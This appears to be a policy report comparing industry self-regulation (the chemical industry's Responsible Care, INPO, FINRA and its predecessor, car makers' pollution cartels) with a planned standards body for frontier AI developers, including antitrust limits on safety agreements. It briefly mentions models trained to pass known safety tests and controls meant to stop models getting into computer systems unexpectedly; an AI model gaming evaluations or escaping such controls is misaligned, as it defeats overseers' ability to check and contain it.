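American chemical companies also found that the public judged them as a group. The whole industry's reputation suffered after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched a programme called Responsible Care, which required all the association's members to adopt environmental and safety codes.

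The codes contained over 100 management practices but didn't specify how much a company had to reduce its pollution. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a yearly report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's directors called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently broke the codes, but never had.

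King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Factories had to report their toxic emissions to the government. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each factory's total with the total expected for its size and type, and measured how each company changed from year to year.

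Members did not improve faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in the main comparison, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. The researchers are therefore more confident that the programme didn't help than that it did harm. The companies that joined had also tended to pollute more than others of their size and type.

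The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Its progress sped up after 1990, but mostly among non-members, possibly because Responsible Care drew critics' attention to them.

King and Lenox blame Responsible Care's weak results on its lack of sanctions. Without inspections, a heavy polluter could join for the programme's good name and then do little, because outsiders couldn't easily tell it from a careful member. This is plausible, but their data include no chemical programme with sanctions, so they couldn't measure how much sanctions would have helped. They compare Responsible Care with INPO, which had sanctions but also had fewer members, less competition between them and a strong regulator behind it. Responsible Care's members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

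The association later replaced the codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The table compares the original version with INPO.

| Safety decision | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| What to test | INPO decides, using objectives written with the industry | Each company set its own targets |
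| What access testers get | INPO expects members to host full inspections | The programme required no outside inspection |
| Who sees the results | The owner and often its insurer see the report, and other chief executives see the rating | The association received each company's assessment of itself |
| What counts as passing | INPO gives the rating | Each company judged its own progress |
| Whether to stop operations | INPO can press the owner, but only the NRC can order it | The company decided |

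INPO's members have handed decisions on one subject, staff training, to a more independent body, the National Nuclear Accrediting Board. The board can put a plant's training programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. No more than two of the five members of each panel may come from utilities.

INPO's effect on safety is harder to measure than Responsible Care's, because every American nuclear operator belongs to it, which leaves no non-members for comparison. INPO reported that a typical plant had about six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, while most had none by 2007. But the NRC also changed its oversight after Three Mile Island, and larger, more experienced companies took over many plants. INPO's inspections also didn't prevent serious damage to the reactor vessel lid at the Davis-Besse plant, discovered in 2002, which INPO traced partly to a weak safety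 culture.

### Did INPO need monopolies?

When INPO began, most of its members were regional monopolies whose prices were set by government regulators, so a utility lost no customers by helping another run its plant better. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to sell their power at market prices.

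Taylor and Wolak warned that market prices could tempt an owner to keep an unsafe plant running. They put a reactor's running costs at about $15 per megawatt-hour and the usual market price at $50 to $60, but the price in Texas reached $3,000 in the summer of 2011. An owner who closed a 1,000-megawatt reactor for ten hours for a safety check would give up about $400,000 at a price of $55, and about $30 million at $3,000.

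The evidence so far is more reassuring. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in several safety measures at reactors that utilities sold and at those they kept. Safety improved after the sales, and the sold reactors also produced more electricity. In *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), Hausman explains that managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents, since a plant that has to shut down has no electricity to sell.

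These results show that safety didn't visibly decline when owners faced market prices, at least while INPO and the NRC were both monitoring the reactors. They can't rule out a higher risk of a very rare disaster, which might not appear in the data for decades. They also don't show that INPO caused the improvement, since the reactors in both groups belonged to it.

INPO's example is less informative about direct rivals such as AI developers, which take customers from each other. A nuclear plant can normally sell all the power it produces, however well the plant in the next state is doing, because more expensive power stations usually set the market price. INPO's members also agree not to use what they learn from it for commercial advantage, and they keep cost and sales data private.

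Start-ups designing new kinds of reactor may provide a better test. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. INPO was in contact with many other newcomers, and in July it accepted its first advanced reactor company, TerraPower, as a member (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026).

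The NRC plans to inspect plants less often. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, justifies this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does." But Peach Bottom's managers resisted INPO until the NRC closed their plant. If the NRC relies on INPO and inspects less itself, INPO may find it harder to get a stubborn owner to comply.

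### An INPO for AI

Some writers on AI see nuclear power as a useful precedent. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws on nuclear power and aviation to argue that voluntary bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum can use developers' expertise and resources well. The research organisation RAND's possible models for AI security include an industry-led consortium that certifies firms.

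The oil industry considered the same idea after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the spill, said that any oil industry version of INPO would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The history of Peach Bottom supports that condition, which would also apply to AI.

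Parts of INPO's design could work for AI even without a regulator. A tester could give each developer a frank private report and tell the other members only that developer's rating. However, a rating for dangerous capabilities might reveal how advanced a model was. Insurers could read the reports and charge careless developers more, but this would give the tester much power only if developers needed insurance as badly as reactor owners do.

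The shared danger that holds INPO together may be weaker in AI. AI developers may be more like banks than nuclear utilities in this respect, because a government that thinks its economy or army needs AI would hesitate to shut the industry down after an accident at one developer.

Developers also have more to gain from each other's troubles than nuclear operators do. When Peach Bottom closed, Philadelphia Electric kept supplying its customers with power bought elsewhere. An AI developer that had to withdraw its main model for two years would probably lose most of its customers to competitors, including those whose executives sat on the panel that criticised it. It would therefore have good reason to fight the verdict.

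## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and its model, FINRA

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body for AI developers, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They have modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. The new body would have no government oversight, whereas a federal regulator can close a plant if the utility ignores INPO.

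FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its own members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. The three companies' plan so far has no equivalent of the SEC.

### Hassabis's proposal

The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. The federal government would oversee it, and industry would provide most of its money. The body would choose benchmarks and classify any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily give it access to these models up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before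 it could be sold in the United States.

Developers would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis also thought the body might coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. He wanted a board with a majority of independent members, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers, and hoped the body would be running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

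Two details would weaken the proposal. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could comply by giving testers its model two days before launch, which is about as long as Irregular usually gets. The proposal also sets no date for making the tests compulsory and doesn't specify who would decide that they were good enough. If the developers had a say, they could prolong the voluntary stage by continuing to find faults in the tests.

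Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who now runs a safety non-profit, objected to the second gap. He saw the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise timetable for making them compulsory, as Kahn reports in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, however, endorsed the proposal, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump who has generally opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation.

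### How federal oversight dropped out

For a few weeks the government seemed likely to take part. Bloomberg reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator under the SEC, and that the White House was reviewing it. Officials drafted an executive order, but Stan reports that it did not win enough support inside the administration.

Two company chiefs may have helped to stop the plan. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, attributes its failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Zuckerberg reportedly also advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). These accounts are compatible, since officials who already doubted the plan would have found it easier to drop once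 two such powerful executives opposed it.

The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. The three companies were already talking when Dario Amodei publicly called on 12 September for developers to coordinate, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*.

The three companies therefore didn't start out trying to avoid federal oversight. But the second stage of Hassabis's plan needed a government, because only a government can bar a model from the American market. Without government involvement, the plan may never get past its voluntary stage.

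### Planned tasks and unfilled posts

Most of what is public about the Authority comes from a report that The Information published on 24 September, based on people familiar with the plan. As 李 relays it, the Authority would have four tasks:

- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specify how developers should carry out safety promises they have already made voluntarily
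- certify auditors and audit firms.

The third task could matter more than it seems. Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a Bengali account of the same report, describes it as turning the promises into specific standards that somebody can test. A promise to "test thoroughly for dangerous capabilities" is hard to break, but if a developer promised outside testers 20 working days with the model before adding safeguards and gave them only 12, the shortfall would be easy to check and the developer would have to explain it.

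Certifying auditors would help less, because it could keep out incompetent ones but a developer could still choose the most lenient auditor on the approved list. Nothing in the reports suggests that the Authority would assign and pay the auditors itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

The working group has discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. They include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. Prothom Alo reports that the companies have contacted Krishnan and Prabhakar about the top job. Some of the others had heard nothing when The Information published its report, and it was unclear whether all were still under consideration.

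The possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre. Christiano also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which would probably disqualify him from a public seat on FINRA's board, though an adviser doesn't need to meet that standard. People who understand frontier models have often worked with the companies that build them, so the Authority will struggle to find experts without such ties.

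The companies have not settled whether the Authority will test models itself or who can join. Some in the working group think the government's centre lacks the resources to test frontier models properly and want to add to its tests. Stan notes that the reports describe no enforcement powers. By early December the companies had apparently not announced a launch, a charter or a chief executive.

One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that the new body would achieve much, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about a risk by founding another organisation. The Forum's promised advisory board may never have met, which gives some support to this view.

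### The missing eighths

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), failed badly while its members were in charge. It policed share dealers and also owned Nasdaq, the market where many of them traded. Dealers largely governed NASD and sat on the committees that disciplined other dealers.

A dealer makes money from the spread, the gap between the price at which it buys a share and the higher price at which it sells. In the early 1990s dealers quoted most of these prices in eighths of a dollar, or steps of 12.5 cents. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz studied the quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. For 70 of them, dealers almost never used an odd number of eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. Dealers in similar shares on other American exchanges used the full range of eighths.

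If every quote is an even number of eighths of a dollar, the smallest possible spread is 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250, compared with $125 with a spread of one eighth. Any dealer could have attracted customers by offering a price in between. Since hardly any did, Christie and Schultz asked whether the dealers were tacitly colluding.

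Newspapers reported the finding on 26 May 1994. The next day, dealers in Microsoft, Amgen and Cisco shares began to use odd eighths, and spreads fell by nearly half. Christie and Schultz documented the change in a second paper with Jeffrey Harris. Such a sudden change by so many competing dealers is hard to explain innocently.

The NASD appointed a committee under former senator Warren Rudman to review its governance. In 1995 the committee recommended separating the regulation of dealers from the running of the market and giving outsiders more seats. In August 1996 the SEC published a report concluding that dealers had gained undue influence over the NASD's enforcement, and that the NASD had failed to properly investigate their pricing or to enforce several of its rules against them.

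The SEC found that the NASD had pursued certain small firms with a vigour it rarely showed towards dealers. These firms used Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders to trade with dealers who were slow to update their prices, which cost the dealers money. An AI standards body could go wrong in the same way if its founders directed its attention to smaller competitors.

The NASD accepted a censure without admitting or denying the findings. It promised to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years and to reserve at least half the seats on its boards for people outside the industry. It moved regulation into a separate subsidiary and later sold Nasdaq. In 2007 it combined with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

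Throughout the scandal, the NASD had advantages that the planned AI body may never get: the law required most dealers to join, the NASD could expel them, and the SEC supervised it. The dealers still gained control. The SEC's supervision became useful once outsiders had exposed the problem, because the SEC could then insist on reform.

Those outsiders found the problem because researchers could obtain detailed records of dealers' quotes. Tests of an unreleased AI model leave no such record. The Authority could create one by publishing, for every model, which tests it ran, how long the testers had, which safeguards were on and how the developer responded. Even if the most dangerous results stayed secret, researchers could then notice if, say, the three founders' models always got shorter tests than anyone else's.

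### FINRA's board, fees and supervisor

FINRA is a private non-profit funded mainly by its members' fees. It writes rules for brokers, licenses them, watches trading for manipulation and settles their disputes with customers, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. It can also fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks its rules.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes how the SEC supervises FINRA. FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval, and the SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them. A firm that loses a FINRA disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

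FINRA's board has 10 industry governors and 12 public governors, who can have no material business relationship with a member firm. The public governors can outvote the industry even if all ten industry governors vote together. But the industry governors need only two public governors to join them for a majority, so the public governors' independence needs regular checking. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns of "composition drift", in which public governors gradually acquire conflicts of interest that shift the board's priorities.

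The legal duty to join protects FINRA more than the composition of its board does. A broker that dislikes a ruling can't withdraw its fees and keep serving the public, so it can't bargain with FINRA by threatening to leave, as Motorola did with Sematech.

Courts have limited what FINRA can do with this power. FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah broker, through a fast-track procedure. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington let the proceedings continue but barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion would probably have destroyed the firm at once, and the court thought a private body probably couldn't use such power without government control. The ruling was preliminary, but its reasoning applies to other private regulators. Thomas points out that the same legal doctrine prevents a self-regulatory organisation's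 rules from taking effect without government approval.

The Authority can't be both independent of the government and able to put a developer out of business. If membership is voluntary, the Authority could expel a member without outside approval, because the developer could go on selling its models. If Congress made membership a condition of selling models, expulsion would be a serious threat, but the courts would then expect a government supervisor to review it.

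Despite these powers, critics think FINRA is too lenient. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring brokers over investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules.

The consultancy SLCG found that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted" but labelled none in the first year. By SLCG's count, at least 13 firms deserved the label. SLCG advises on lawsuits over investments, so it may be inclined to judge brokers harshly, but its finding that FINRA labelled none doesn't depend on that judgement.

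### What the founders could copy by contract

The three companies could adopt some of FINRA's features without a new law by writing them into the Authority's charter or into a contract that each member signs.

| Feature | At FINRA | In the planned Authority | Could a charter or contract supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | The law requires brokers that serve the public to join | Undecided | Partly: it could stop members from leaving, but couldn't make others join |
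| Power to expel | Yes, subject to SEC review | Not described | Yes, but an expelled developer could keep selling its models |
| Public directors | A majority of the board | Hassabis wanted a majority, but no charter is public | Yes |
| A supervisor | The SEC | None | No |

Three developers can agree to remain members for ten years and to pay a large penalty for leaving early. That would remove most of the threat of exit, the main reason to make membership compulsory. But the agreement would not bind a developer that never signed, and Meta's chief executive has already opposed the idea.

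The founders would give up the least by adding public directors. Thomas recommends that all member firms elect the industry's directors, instead of each firm having its own seat as in the Frontier Model Forum. An elected director has to keep the support of several rivals, so is less able to push a rule that helps only one of them. He would also require each independent candidate to win separate majorities of the industry governors and the sitting independent governors. This would keep out people the industry can't work with, but it would also let the industry block a candidate for being too strict.

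Funding from members raises a problem that changing the allocation of board seats cannot fix. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry funding of AI tests with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. It proposes that AI companies pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, but contribute no money to defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. Thomas would put a levy on firms that sell computing power. Those firms would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer could threaten the budget.

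Either idea would make the Authority less dependent on its founders than Hassabis's plan would, since he expected industry to provide most of the money. He had a practical reason to look to industry, because few charities could pay for the Authority's staff every year. Thomas puts the going rate for a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, so 100 of them would cost $100 million a year, not including chip rental.

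A charter can't supply the supervisor, because the founders could later amend it. They could appoint a panel of retired judges and promise to obey it, but they could also abolish that panel, whereas they can't abolish the SEC. Thomas adds that a supervisor can also set a deadline for a rule on a given subject and write its own if the industry's body fails to produce a good one. Without that threat, members of a self-regulatory organisation do best by writing one set of undemanding rules and then stopping.

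### The government's testing centre

The obvious candidate for supervisor is a small centre in the Commerce Department that already tests AI models. The administration recently renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before release, and renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

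*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. At Thomas's rate of pay, the whole budget would hire ten engineers. Kahn writes that the administration dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. Since then the head of the centre's parent institute has also served as the centre's acting director.

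Two former officials told Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to the White House. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. Neither side can point to a finding that has changed, and outsiders would have trouble spotting one because the centre no longer publishes its research.

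Before these reports appeared, Thomas recommended building the supervisor around the centre. He accepted that any federal supervisor would be open to political pressure, because the president can now dismiss the leaders of agencies that used to be independent. His design therefore relies on the self-regulatory body's own board, whose members the president can't remove, to resist political interference. The supervisor would provide legal force. The planned Authority would have no such legal backing, and nobody yet knows how independent its board will be.

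### The White House accord

The administration has preferred voluntary promises. In September Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed. Officials met the companies on 3 December to agree on dates, as CNA reports:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models |
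| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

The auditors may start work a month before the standards they need are in place, and each company could adopt different ones. The new Authority could give all the auditors a common set, but its founders hope to launch it at about the same time, so the first audits will probably take place without one.

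Zuckerberg and Huang opposed a new regulator, yet both their companies signed the accord. The most likely explanation is that the accord leaves every safety decision to the company. Each firm hires its own auditor and has a committee of its own board review its compliance. The Associated Press reports that the administration hasn't explained how it will check whether the companies keep their promises.

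State governments may provide some of the legal force that the federal government has withheld. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. In November California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations, summarised in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), that would go much further. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent tests throughout a model's development, and be able to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. It could also limit how far developers use AI to design new AI without human involvement.

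Most of this would need new legislation, but California has already passed laws that overlap with the Authority's plans. One creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and another sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. If California accepted auditors certified by the Authority, that certification would become valuable, and the state could act partly as a supervisor by demanding changes before accepting it. If the state instead kept its own list with stricter rules, developers might have little use for the Authority's certification.

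### Would it favour the largest developers?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times reports that he agrees AI needs rules but objects to who would write them and whose interests they would protect.

Part of the worry is that certification could cost smaller developers a larger share of their sales. If it took $10 million a year in staff and computing, that would be 0.1 per cent of sales for a developer with sales of $10 billion, and 10 per cent for one with sales of $100 million. Axios notes that the three founders already have the lawyers and security teams the process would need.

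Hassabis answers that models below the frontier would be exempt, including those that start-ups and universities build. He adds that any organisation could qualify as a frontier developer by building a good enough model. 李 reports that the first round of evaluations would probably also leave out Meta and many open-source developers. The exemption addresses the problem of cost, at least while certification remains voluntary.

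The exemption doesn't address Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules, because an exempt company would presumably have no vote. It also wouldn't help much if large customers began to insist on certified models, because a small developer would then have to meet standards written by its three largest competitors to win their business. Hassabis told Axios that being classed as a frontier developer would carry prestige, and the greater that prestige, the greater the disadvantage for companies without the label.

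Thomas would let the supervisor decide which companies count as frontier developers, because the existing members would benefit from setting the boundary. He would also define the group broadly enough to include start-ups developing new models, so that they could vote. In a body without a supervisor, the public directors could decide this without the founders. The Authority could also test small developers' models at a reduced price, which would cost the founders little compared with what they spend on computing.

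### Could it police its founders?

Many critics of the plan think companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves at all. Stan reports that Bill Gates has said self-regulation isn't enough for AI. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called self-regulation "not viable" in response to Hassabis's proposal in July.

The founders would largely agree that the Authority isn't enough, since Hassabis and Amodei have both called for federal oversight. They can fairly argue that they are building what they can while the government refuses to act, and that a future government could more easily take over a body with working tests and trained staff than build one from scratch.

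Zuckerberg rejects the need for coordination and, according to Fladgate, thinks developers already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace. The summer's incidents weaken this argument because they involved four of the largest developers, including his own company.

Thomas's reason to expect enforcement is that each rule burdens some developers more than others, so at least one member will usually gain when the body enforces it against a rival. This is plausible for a rule that one member finds much harder to meet than the rest. But Nasdaq's dealers were rivals too, and for years they didn't try to win each other's customers by quoting narrower spreads, because they all profited from wide ones. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might similarly tolerate a weak rule on, say, how long testers get with a new model, because a stricter one would slow all three down.

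### The plan and the five safety decisions

Compared with Hassabis's proposal, the three companies' plan leaves much more open.

| Safety decision | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | The companies' plan, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| What to test | The body decides, at first with developers' help | The Authority writes standards and may also run tests |
| What access testers get | Developers lend models voluntarily for up to 30 days, then have to submit them | The Authority supports outside testing, but the reports mention no right of access |
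| Who sees the results | Developers publish technical details of their models, but the proposal has no rule on test results | The Authority writes rules for reporting incidents |
| What counts as passing | The body decides | The Authority turns the companies' existing promises into standards |
| Whether to delay or stop a model | Models eventually have to pass before going on sale, and the body may coordinate a slowdown | The reports describe no such power |

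The Authority could gain real influence over the pass mark. If it publishes a precise standard and a founder's model fails, the founder will have to explain the failure to customers, governments and its own board. But a standard that starts from promises the companies have already made is unlikely to require much that they don't already do.

The founders could also give the Authority some power over releases by contract. Suppose each founder deposits $500 million with a bank and forfeits the money if it releases a model before the Authority finishes testing it. A developer that would lose $300 million in profit by waiting six weeks would then wait, but one that would lose $1 billion would be better off financially if it released the model and gave up the deposit. A government agency could forbid the release no matter how much profit the developer would lose by waiting.

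A deposit of that size would still stop many early releases, and no law requires the founders to wait for a supervisor before trying it. But rivals that signed such a contract would be agreeing to keep products off the market, which competition law may not allow.

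## Car makers' joint pollution research, and competition law for AI safety agreements

American and European competition authorities have each taken action against car makers, alleging that they used their joint work on air pollution to hold back cleaner cars. A contract that made AI developers forfeit a deposit for releasing a model early could face a similar challenge.

### Smog controls in the United States

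By the early 1950s, researchers had traced much of Los Angeles's smog to cars, and county officials were pressing the manufacturers for a solution. In 1953 their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, responded by setting up a committee on exhaust gases. Two years later, its members agreed to share their pollution-control patents without charging each other royalties.

The joint research avoided duplicate work and let every car maker use whatever any of them invented, but it also meant none of them would gain much by inventing something first. Research in the spillover model cuts costs, whereas a smog device makes a car more expensive and mostly benefits people other than its buyer. Companies that decided together could all leave the device off and avoid the expense.

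In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete in developing, installing or publicising pollution controls. By 1961 they were fitting new cars in California with a device that returns leaking gases to the engine. The department alleged, for example, that they could have fitted it nationwide on their 1962 models but agreed to wait until 1963.

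The government also alleged that the car makers had agreed in early 1964 to try to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. That June, California approved four exhaust-control devices made by outside companies, which under state law made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The car makers then met the earlier date with their own equipment. Whether or not they had conspired, they moved faster once outside companies had working devices and the state could require controls.

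The companies denied the charges, and no court tested the evidence. In October 1969 a judge approved a consent decree, which is a settlement that a court can enforce. It included no finding or admission of guilt. The decree barred the companies from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential information about them, and it limited the joint statements they could make to regulators about emission standards. They also had to license the shared patents to anyone free of charge.

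### Diesel exhausts in the European Union

In July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had run a cartel from 2009 to 2014. Their engineers had met to discuss a system that sprays a urea solution called AdBlue into diesel exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better, but the driver has to refill the tank sooner or the car needs a bigger one.

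The companies agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should go between refills, and shared their estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use. Each could therefore be confident that the others wouldn't clean exhaust gas better than the law required, although the technology allowed it. Without the agreement, any of them could have tried to win customers with a cleaner diesel car.

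The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. All three admitted taking part. The Commission reduced the fines partly because it had never before condemned a cartel solely for restricting technical development. It had no evidence that the companies had coordinated the illegal software behind Volkswagen's separate emissions scandal.

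The Commission also told the companies that it was acceptable to standardise the opening for refilling the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for the fluid, and jointly develop software to control the dose. This cooperation made the system easier to build and use, and left each company free to decide how clean its cars would be.

### How American law treats agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every agreement "in restraint of trade". As Felstead explains the case law, a court has up to three questions to answer:

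1. Did the firms agree? A developer that decides alone to delay a model hasn't broken Section 1, even if its rivals then make the same choice for their own reasons.
2. Is it a kind of agreement that courts condemn outright? Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output usually are. Lawyers call them illegal per se, and the firms get no chance to argue that theirs did some good.
3. If not, does it harm competition more than it helps? Courts decide most cases under this test, called the rule of reason.

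Courts applying the rule of reason count only benefits to competition, such as better or cheaper products, so safety agreements are harder to defend than the rule's name suggests. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites a Supreme Court case about an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would produce dangerous engineering. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

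The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share enforcement, but state attorneys general and private parties can also sue. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the loss. If customers proved that a joint delay had cost them $400 million, the developers would owe $1.2 billion.

Congress softened these rules for joint research in 1984 and extended the protection to joint production in 1993. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If its members have notified the two agencies, they owe only actual damages if they lose in court ($400 million in the example) and may recover their legal fees if they win. Felstead thinks jointly designing and running safety tests would probably qualify.

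The protection doesn't cover agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products. The Act could therefore protect a testing laboratory run jointly by three developers, but it probably wouldn't protect a rule that no member may sell a model that fails the laboratory's tests.

In 2004 Congress extended the Act to bodies that write technical standards. To qualify, a body must be open, balance the interests involved and allow appeals. The Act protects the body but not the companies taking part. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might qualify if it admitted other developers and users on fair terms, but its founders could still be sued over what they agreed there.

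### The missing guidelines

From 2000, companies could also consult federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These described "safety zones", in which the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration. One covered firms with no more than 20 per cent of the market between them, and another covered joint research if at least three independent efforts could substitute for it. Felstead doubts that either would have helped frontier developers, because there are so few of them.

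The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They considered the guidelines out of step with later court decisions and reliant on outdated methods, according to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

As far as the public record shows, nothing has replaced the guidelines. The agencies began an inquiry into new ones in February 2026 and asked for comments by 24 April. National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Launch Inquiry into Updating Antitrust Guidance for Business Collaborations* (2026) notes that the agencies judge each case separately in the meantime, so businesses have to work out the rules for themselves. The agencies were still at work in July, according to U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

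AI developers may get narrower guidance sooner. In 2014 the agencies said that firms could normally share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in September 2026 that the administration was considering whether to update this guidance for AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

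A developer can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which officials say how they would respond to a particular plan. Neither a review nor new guidelines would bind private plaintiffs or the states, and a later administration could take a different position.

### Sharing test results

Most sharing of safety information is probably already lawful. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, worries more about uncertainty about the law, because a cautious company may avoid cooperation that a court would have allowed.

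The legal risk depends on what the shared results reveal. If developer A tells its rivals that a certain kind of prompt gets round its safeguards, they can check their own models for the same weakness, and they learn little about A's plans. But if A reports that a model due in March is twice as good at hacking as its current one, its rivals learn what A will sell and when. They might then relax their own efforts or change their launch dates, much as each German car maker could settle for a smaller tank once it knew the others' plans. A tester that tells rivals about a model's hazards but withholds its capability scores and launch date would therefore reduce both the legal risk and the pressure to race.

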